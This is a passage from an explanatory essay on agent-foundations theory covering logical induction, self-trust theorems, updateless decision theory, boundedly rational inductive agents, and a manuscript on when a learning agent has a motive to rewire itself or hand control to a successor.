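The waiting times soon become enormous, but the trader never risks more than 60 cents and the profits have no limit, so the trader exploits the market. A trader who buys only when the price is below 95 cents would make at least 5 cents on every share, so in a logical inductor the price can fall below 95 cents on only finitely many of the days when this trader looks. The same argument works for 99 cents, or any other figure below $1. From some day onwards, the inductor therefore assigns φₙ a probability of at least 99 per cent by day n, although the proof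 won't arrive until day 2ⁿ.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any list of theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time, however long the theorems take to prove. If there is no pattern to find, the inductor's probabilities settle on the right frequency. For example, if digits of π are too far along to calculate and no efficient method can predict them, the inductor eventually gives each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent.

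Logical inductors can also come to trust their axioms without proving them sound. If the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, an inductor that uses them becomes confident that no proof of up to, say, 2ⁿ symbols derives a contradiction from them. It never becomes certain that they are consistent in general. The old program at the dam could not act on this kind of confidence, because it could act only on what it had proved.

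### Trusting a price that doesn't exist yet

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences about calculations, including the calculations that produce its own later prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several results about these probabilities, including that the inductor's price for a sentence today is approximately the average of the prices it might have later, weighted by the probability it now assigns to each. This resembles van Fraassen's Reflection principle.

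The self-trust theorem concerns a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂ and so on that a program can write out in polynomial time. For each day n, choose a later day f(n), such as 2ⁿ, and let Lₙ be the price that φₙ will have on that later day. (The function f must be one that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n).) Let pₙ be a threshold between 0 and 1, which may depend on the prices so far in the way that a trader's orders can. The theorem states that

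Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Ind(Lₙ > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Ind(Lₙ > pₙ)).

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind(Lₙ > pₙ) is a gradual test of whether the later price Lₙ exceeds the threshold pₙ. It is 0 if Lₙ is at or below pₙ, 1 if Lₙ is above pₙ by more than a small margin δₙ, and rises linearly in between. The margins must also be computable in polynomial time. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

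Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the inductor assigns a 25 per cent probability to the later price being clearly above it. The right side is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the inductor must assign a probability of at least about 20 per cent to "φₙ is true and its later price is above 80 cents". Its probability for φₙ, given a later price above 80 cents, is therefore at least about 0.2/0.25, or 80 per cent. This can be true even if φₙ costs only 30 cents today.

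A possible trade shows why the theorem is plausible. Let C be "the later price of φ is above 80 cents". Suppose C costs 25 cents today and "φ and C" costs 10 cents. A trader buys a share in "φ and C" for 10 cents and sells four-fifths of a share in C for 20 cents, leaving 10 cents. If C is false, both shares are worthless and the trader keeps the 10 cents. If C is true, the trader owes 80 cents. But "φ and C" is then worth as much as φ, which sells for more than 80 cents, so the trader can sell it, pay the debt and keep at least 10 cents. If the market kept offering prices like these, the trader could make unlimited profits.

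The test must be gradual because a sharp one would make the theorem false. Suppose φₙ is "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". Given that the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so the inductor is right to give it a probability near zero instead of deferring to the later price. But given only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor gives φₙ a probability of about one half.

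This is trust in a reasoner whose beliefs the inductor cannot yet compute. The theorem refers to the later price only by the description "the price of φₙ on day f(n)", which takes very little time to write down, whereas computing the price may take far longer than the inductor has on day n. The later reasoner also has a longer list of proved theorems and has had more time to learn from its traders, but it may still make mistakes. The theorem therefore does not assume predictable choices, logical omniscience or perfect rationality, although it is about beliefs and not yet about choices.

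It also covers thinking for longer, which Good's theorem does not. In the example of free information, suppose that the payoff of option one depends on whether some distant digit of π is even. If an inductor predicts that it will have settled the digit by day f(n), it values waiting until then to choose at about 7.5, and choosing at once at about 7. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of self-trust for estimates of quantities, which supports waiting when there is a long series of such choices. The argument requires that the payoffs don't depend on how the agent decides.

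### When one inductor judges another

Demski asked in 2026 when an inductor that represents human inquiry should trust one that represents AI. This is a question about trusting a different reasoner rather than a later self. Logical inductors can represent inquiry in general because their sentences don't have to be about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a sentence could be about a dot in a webcam image, and the inductor would then learn to predict what the camera will show.

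The self-trust theorem doesn't answer the question. The trader in the example above could pay the debt because the later price of φ was a price in the same market. Now let C be "the AI inductor's price for φ is above 80 cents". If C is true, the trader still has to sell φ in the human market, where its price may be only 30 cents. The trader would then lose 40 cents, so such prices can persist in the human market without offering a sure profit.

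A good record could justify some trust. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who had to assess results that Srinivasa Ramanujan often stated without rigorous proof. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could begin to trust later results that he could not prove himself. Similarly, if the AI inductor's confident claims keep turning out to be true, traders who follow them will make money in the human market and move its prices.

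But the theorem behind this comparison assumes that every statement on the list is a theorem. If an AI system were reliable only about claims that people could eventually check, its record on those claims would be a poor guide to the rest. Some questions may never produce a record. When the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, an inductor's price for it settles strictly between $0 and $1, but the criterion doesn't determine the value. Two inductors with the same axioms could therefore disagree forever without either being exploitable.

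### From beliefs to decisions

All the guarantees about an inductor's beliefs on individual days, including its trust in itself, concern what happens as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that no program can compute how long the inductor will take to reach a given accuracy. If someone replaced the prices for the first billion days with nonsense, the sequence would still be a logical inductor. This is a serious limitation for an agent that has to decide once whether to hand over control to a successor, because it needs good beliefs about that successor on the day it decides, and the theorem doesn't guarantee them for any particular day.

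The known algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues intended it as a theoretical standard that might lead to practical methods combining a small number of simple traders. They left open whether such methods would work well.

A logical inductor also isn't an agent. It assigns probabilities to all sentences without regard to which of them matter for a decision, so it can't focus its computation on the one calculation that would settle what to do. Building an agent from it requires adding goals, a way to direct its computation, and a rule for turning probabilities into actions.

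The obvious rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility under the inductor's current prices, but this brings back the five-and-ten problem. The estimated utility of an action the agent never takes comes to depend on the ratio of two tiny prices, and the logical induction criterion does little to keep that ratio reasonable.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the same difficulty in mathematics. In 1993 a mathematician who supposed that Fermat's last theorem was false could reasonably conclude that certain unusual elliptic curves exist. Once someone has proved the theorem, its falsehood implies every statement, including that 1 = 2. An inductor may have reasonable beliefs about such a supposition while the question is open, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee that it will. Without that guarantee, an inductor doesn't supply the logical counterfactuals that an agent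 needs to compare its possible actions.

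## Proving self-trust for an agent that learns

A version of Theorem 3 for agents with limited computation needs an account of computational uncertainty. In the last part of *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues sketch how such a theorem might use logical induction, but the prior is an immediate problem. An updateless agent judges every choice by its prior. A logical inductor's closest equivalent is its prices from the first few days, before it has done much computation, which can be almost anything.

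Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of π instead of a coin, so that an even digit counts as heads and an odd digit as tails. An inductor that has had time to learn how such digits behave will price "the digit is even" at about 50 cents, and by those prices the agent should pay. But if the price on the first day happened to be 99 cents, paying was then worth

0.99 × (−$10) + 0.01 × $100 = −$8.90.

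An agent bound to its first-day beliefs will refuse to pay, however well it understands π by the time Omega asks. Using the prices from a much later day doesn't solve the problem either, because by then the agent may have calculated that the digit is even, and paying would look like a certain loss of $10.

*Coherent Care* considers the need for a prior a real drawback of UDT, and describes choosing which mathematical truths the prior should include as one of the main philosophical problems for UDT's supporters. Causal and evidential decision theory avoid this drawback because they need only the agent's current beliefs. The essay suggests that an agent could keep a prior alongside its current beliefs as part of its state of mind, so the prior could change when the agent acquires new concepts.

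### When evidence should count

Demski and colleagues want an updateless agent to recover from a bad prior once it has better information. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which every bias of Omega's coin is equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration flips before the flip that counts. As before, Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid after heads.

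In Version A, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstration it actually saw. If the agent's probability of heads is now h, paying is worth

−10h + 100(1 − h) = 100 − 110h dollars.

The average gain from paying is positive when h is below 10/11, so the agent should pay below that figure and refuse above it. If every bias is equally likely before the flips, then after k heads in n flips the probability of another head, h, is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After nine heads in ten flips, h is 10/12 and paying gains $8.33 on average. After ten heads in ten flips, h is 11/12 and paying loses 83 cents on average. With ten demonstration flips, the agent should therefore refuse only if they all land heads.

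In Version B, Omega considers every demonstration the agent might have seen. If the final flip lands tails, it gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's total chance of paying. Suppose Omega weights each demonstration by how often it would come before a head, and the agent plans to refuse after ten heads. The chance of ten heads followed by another is 1/12, so this plan saves 83 cents on average. But one in six final heads follows a demonstration of ten heads, so the plan also lowers the chance of a reward by a sixth. The final flip lands tails half the time, so the lower chance of a reward costs ½ × ⅙ × $100 = $8.33 on average. Refusing after any other demonstration also costs ten times what it saves. The agent should therefore always pay, as if the coin were fair.

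UDT 1.1 uses the evidence in Version A and ignores it in Version B, although its prior is the same in both. Demski and colleagues explain why by dividing the expected utility of a response into branches, one for each observation o:

E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o),

where φ is the supposition that the agent gives that response. Suppose that the agent's response to one demonstration affects neither the probabilities of the branches nor the utility in any other branch. Then only one term of the sum changes, and the agent chooses as if it had updated on what it saw. This is true in Version A. In Version B, the response after ten heads affects the reward in every branch.

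They want an agent to treat its own thinking the same way. If a week of thought moves the price of "the digit is even" from 99 cents to 50, the agent should use the new price unless Omega's rule gives it a reason to ignore that week's thinking. To state this as a theorem, they must specify what an agent observes when it thinks.

### Treating a change of mind as an observation

A week of calculation changes an agent's beliefs, but no single sentence sums up what it has learned. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's whole list of beliefs, which are the prices its inductor assigns to sentences, as its observation. A policy then gives an action for every list of prices the inductor might reach. Even if the inductor priced only three unrelated sentences, each from $0 to $1 to the nearest cent, there would be 101³ possible lists, or just over a million.

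UDT needs probabilities for these lists, but an ordinary inductor doesn't supply them. On any given day it prices a finite number of sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices is far longer than any sentence it prices. Sam Eisenstat addressed this with Bayesian logical induction, an unpublished construction that Demski and colleagues describe. It separates small sentences, which the market prices, from large ones, which it doesn't. If the number of small sentences grows fast enough, a theorist can assign any prices to the large ones without losing the inductor's guarantees.

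Apart from some rounding, Eisenstat keeps the prices of small sentences. He then requires two things:

- On the supposition that a later price list will be Q, today's probability for any sentence is its price in Q.
- Today's price for any sentence is the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by the probability of each price list.

The first condition is van Fraassen's Reflection applied to a whole list of beliefs. Suppose a sentence costs 60 cents today and will cost either 90 or 30 cents tomorrow. The second condition then requires each outcome to have a probability of one half. If the price rises to 90 cents, the inductor has conditionalised on which list came up. We can then use UDT to ask what the agent would have wanted to do on reaching that list.

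However, these conditions are too weak. An inductor could satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then give probability zero to any price change, including changes that then happen. Demski and colleagues find this solution unsatisfying, partly because the inductor's beliefs about small sentences will probably allow for prices to change.

UDT also needs sensible beliefs about what would happen if it responded to a given price list with a given action. Demski and colleagues suggest two more conditions for this. First, the agent's estimate of A + B should equal its estimate of A plus its estimate of B. Second, as Martín Soto proposed, an agent that believes something about every case should believe it about each case, even one that takes a billion symbols to describe. If the agent is confident that paying Omega always costs $10, it should expect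 paying to cost $10 in whatever state of mind it turns out to be in.

Demski and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that some version of these conditions will let them adapt UDT 1.0 and prove a more realistic tiling theorem. Soto and Demski specified a version of UDT for such agents in 2023, but it didn't lead to a tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues admit that it wasn't very good.

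### When any action could do damage

Demski's next paper on the subject, *Communication & Trust* (September 2025), removes a different idealisation by giving every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic for a physical machine, since a robot can damage its own wiring while lifting a box, and the program at the dam could flood its own control room.

The change can affect whether an agent rewires itself. In the section on UDT 1.0, an agent valued leaving a choice to its later self at 6 and rewiring itself at 7. Suppose leaving the choice is safe, but rewiring has a probability d of wrecking the agent, an outcome worth 0. Rewiring is then worth 7(1 − d), so the agent won't rewire itself if d is above 1/7. But it refrains only because of the risk, and would rewire itself if a safer tool brought d below 1/7. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

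### Agents that test promises

An agent that faces many decisions can learn from its mistakes, so its first beliefs matter less. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, define the boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA), which learns in this way without being logically omniscient. In each round, it chooses from a finite set of options, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. The theory does not refer to the rewards that the other options would have given.

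The agent has a collection of hypotheses, which are fast programs that recommend an option and promise a reward in each round. It must meet two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must go on testing it by following its recommendation. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

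An agent can therefore keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises a high reward only if it has evidence that the hypothesis doesn't deliver what it promises. This solves the five-and-ten problem when the agent faces it repeatedly. Let the $10 note be worth 1 and the $5 note 0.5, and suppose the agent always takes the $5. Its estimates can't stay above 0.5 on average. One hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises 1, so the agent has to test it, and every test pays 1. The agent then has no grounds to keep rejecting the hypothesis, so its estimates must rise to 1. By the first requirement, its average reward must also rise to 1, so it takes the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It never has to work out what would have happened if its program had returned a different output.

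Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a choice that no deterministic, logically omniscient agent can handle. One option pays ½. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and nothing if it doesn't. An omniscient agent would know which option it will choose and what each is worth, but the option it doesn't choose would always be worth more, so no such agent can exist. A BRIA learns to take the ½, because that option always pays what a modest hypothesis promises.

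A computer can run such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount in its account. The winner chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but a small allowance lets them bid again later. The allowances shrink towards zero, so they distort the agent's estimates less and less. Each hypothesis's total allowance still grows without limit, so none is shut out for good. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

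These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the agent cares only about the reward in the current round. It is not updateless, and Oesterheld and colleagues observe that it generally agrees with evidential decision theory. If Omega's request for $10 is a round by itself, the agent will learn to refuse, because refusing always earns more in that round. To use BRIAs in a theorem about UDT, each round has to be large enough to include everything the policy affects.

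### Four sources of error

An anonymous manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, combines BRIAs with Bayesian logical induction to adapt Theorem 3 to an agent that learns. It was online by June 2026, but it is undated and names no journal or conference. Its theorems are best treated as claims until others have checked them.

According to the manuscript, the proof of Theorem 3 relies on omniscience in four places. An agent with limited computation can make a different error in each.

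| Assumption | What the agent may get wrong |
|---|---|
| Fine-Grained Fairness | It may value rewiring itself differently from pretending to and then giving the same response anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | It may expect less from its later choice than from the best option. |
| Action Coordination | It may doubt that choosing responses separately gives the same result as choosing them together. |
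| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | It may doubt that its later response will really be the one that scores highest. |

A shortfall of ε in Faith in Joint Argmax passes through the proof without growing, and the other errors are simply added to it.

The errors in the last two rows are doubts, which a lemma converts into differences in expected utility, again on a scale from 0 to 1. If two suppositions are equivalent whenever some event G occurs, the agent's expected utilities under them differ by at most the probability that G fails under one plus the probability that it fails under the other. If both probabilities are 1 per cent, the difference is at most 0.02. With errors of 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02 in the four places, the agent could prefer rewiring by at most 0.08.

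An agent will rewire itself even if it only slightly prefers to, so the proof requires the errors to shrink. In each round, the agent chooses a pair of responses, one for each of two observations, and the reward depends on the pair. One hypothesis recommends the best pair and promises slightly less than its true value. That promise is true on average, so the agent can't reject it forever. Its average reward therefore approaches the value of the best pair, for the same reason that it learns to take the $10 note.

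If one pair is clearly the best, this also limits how often the agent chooses badly. For example, if every other pair is worth at least 0.1 less and the average shortfall so far is 0.001, the agent has chosen a worse pair in at most 1 per cent of rounds.

The other errors shrink if the agent becomes accurate about its rewards and about which responses are better than others, even if it remains ignorant about everything else. The agent's motive to take a self-modifying action is how much more it values that action than the best action that leaves it unmodified, or zero if it doesn't value it more. According to the main theorem, the average motive over the first T rounds tends to zero as T grows.

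Parts of the argument look doubtful. The manuscript claims that this kind of accuracy is necessary for the result, but an agent whose estimates were all too high by the same amount would be inaccurate and still have no motive to change itself, because the motive depends only on how the estimates compare. The manuscript also describes the agent's decision rule in two ways. In Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent chooses the best pair, while in Knowledge of Decision Procedure it chooses each response separately, as UDT 1.0 does. These rules can disagree, as in the game with the red and green buttons, and the proof can use both only when they agree.

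### Independence, restriction or exploration

The manuscript gives three ways to make them agree. The first requires independence, which means that supposing the agent gives one response must not change its probabilities for the other. It also requires one response to the first observation to be best whatever the agent does at the second. The following values from the manuscript show why independence matters.

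| Response to the first observation | Value if the agent does X at the second | Value if it does Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B in both columns. But suppose the agent thinks that if it does A it will also do Y, and that if it does B it will also do X. It then values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it chooses B. An agent in Newcomb's problem faces a similar conflict, since taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor has done, but is evidence that the predictor left the opaque box empty. Assuming independence rules out this conflict. The button game fails the other requirement, because the best colour for one press depends on the other press.

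An alternative is to drop independence and restrict the theorem to situations where the response that scores highest by itself is at least as good as every other unmodified response, whatever the agent does at the other observation. The agent can check this condition against its own estimates, and its two responses can be correlated. However, the condition still excludes the button game and the values in the table, where B scores highest by itself but is worse than A in both columns. An agent that keeps to the permitted situations can trust itself there, but the best overall outcome may lie outside them.

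The remaining option is for the agent to commit itself to trying every pair of responses infinitely often, while exploring in a smaller and smaller share of rounds. This requires no special pattern in the values. For example, the agent could explore only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, taking the pairs in turn. After a million rounds, it would have explored 1,000 times, or in 0.1 per cent of rounds. In the button game, the agent would eventually learn that two green presses give the highest payoff. It can find out what rewiring itself is worth without doing it, by pretending to rewire and then giving the response that the rewiring would have forced.

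The other two approaches also seem to need exploration. The agent learns a pair's value by trying it, and neither independence nor the restriction to certain situations ensures that it tries every pair. It could keep misjudging the value of some rewiring because it had stopped trying the pair that would correct its estimate.

It is odd to require an updateless agent to commit to exploring, since UDT was supposed to make commitments unnecessary. In a round set aside for exploration, the agent takes an option it thinks is worse. It cares only about the reward in that round, so it would gain by rewiring itself to skip the exploration. The theorem doesn't account for this incentive because it compares rewiring with the best available option, not the option the agent has committed to.

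### What a vanishing average allows

An agent's average motive to rewire itself can tend to zero while lapses continue forever. For example, an agent could have the strongest possible motive in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and none in between. It would have 20 lapses in the first million rounds, so its average motive would be 0.00002, and the average would keep falling. If the agent acts on its motive in one of those rounds and the change is permanent, the theorem may no longer apply to it. The average does not show when this might happen, and the theorem does not specify a round by which the motive must be small.

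Exploration is dangerous wherever mistakes are permanent. The program at the dam would have to try every combination of settings repeatedly, including keeping the gates shut during a flood. A BRIA must also test any hypothesis that keeps predicting a high reward for shutting them. The exploration theorem assumes that the average reward for each pair of responses stays the same from round to round, however often the agent tries that pair. This excludes a world in which one mistake destroys the dam and changes the value of every later choice. The theorem is therefore much better suited to an agent that repeatedly plays the same game and can recover from its mistakes than to one that has to decide once whether to hand over control. The manuscript acknowledges that an agent that decides only once can't use exploration.

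Repetition also makes the agent more predictable. If one pair of responses is clearly the best, the agent gives it in almost every round, and an accurate inductor will come to expect this. The manuscript drops the requirement that the agent be omniscient at the start, but the agent gains trust in its later choice largely by learning what that choice will be. This is compatible with the Vingean principle, since the proof doesn't require the agent to know its choice beforehand, but it falls short of trusting a chess program in a position nobody has seen before.

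The finite list of options may be hard to avoid. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines agents that accept a change to themselves only after verifying it. Using programs that refer to their own descriptions, it identifies a gap in such checks that better measures of quality cannot close by themselves. Its remedy is to limit how long an evaluation may take and to consider only finitely many proposals. The agent in *Tiling Without Omniscience* is similarly limited to finitely many actions and observations and a fixed amount of computing time. A successor that invents new kinds of action would not fit into the agent's table of values.

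A successor that runs its own inductor wouldn't fit either, because, as in Theorem 3, the agent judges both the change and the alternative with a single set of beliefs. The anonymous author suggests borrowing a communication mechanism from Demski's 2025 paper. The old agent would tell the successor which beliefs matter for its decisions and commit it to keeping those accurate, instead of trying to predict the successor's actions. The manuscript leaves open how the old agent would then value a successor that disagreed with it.
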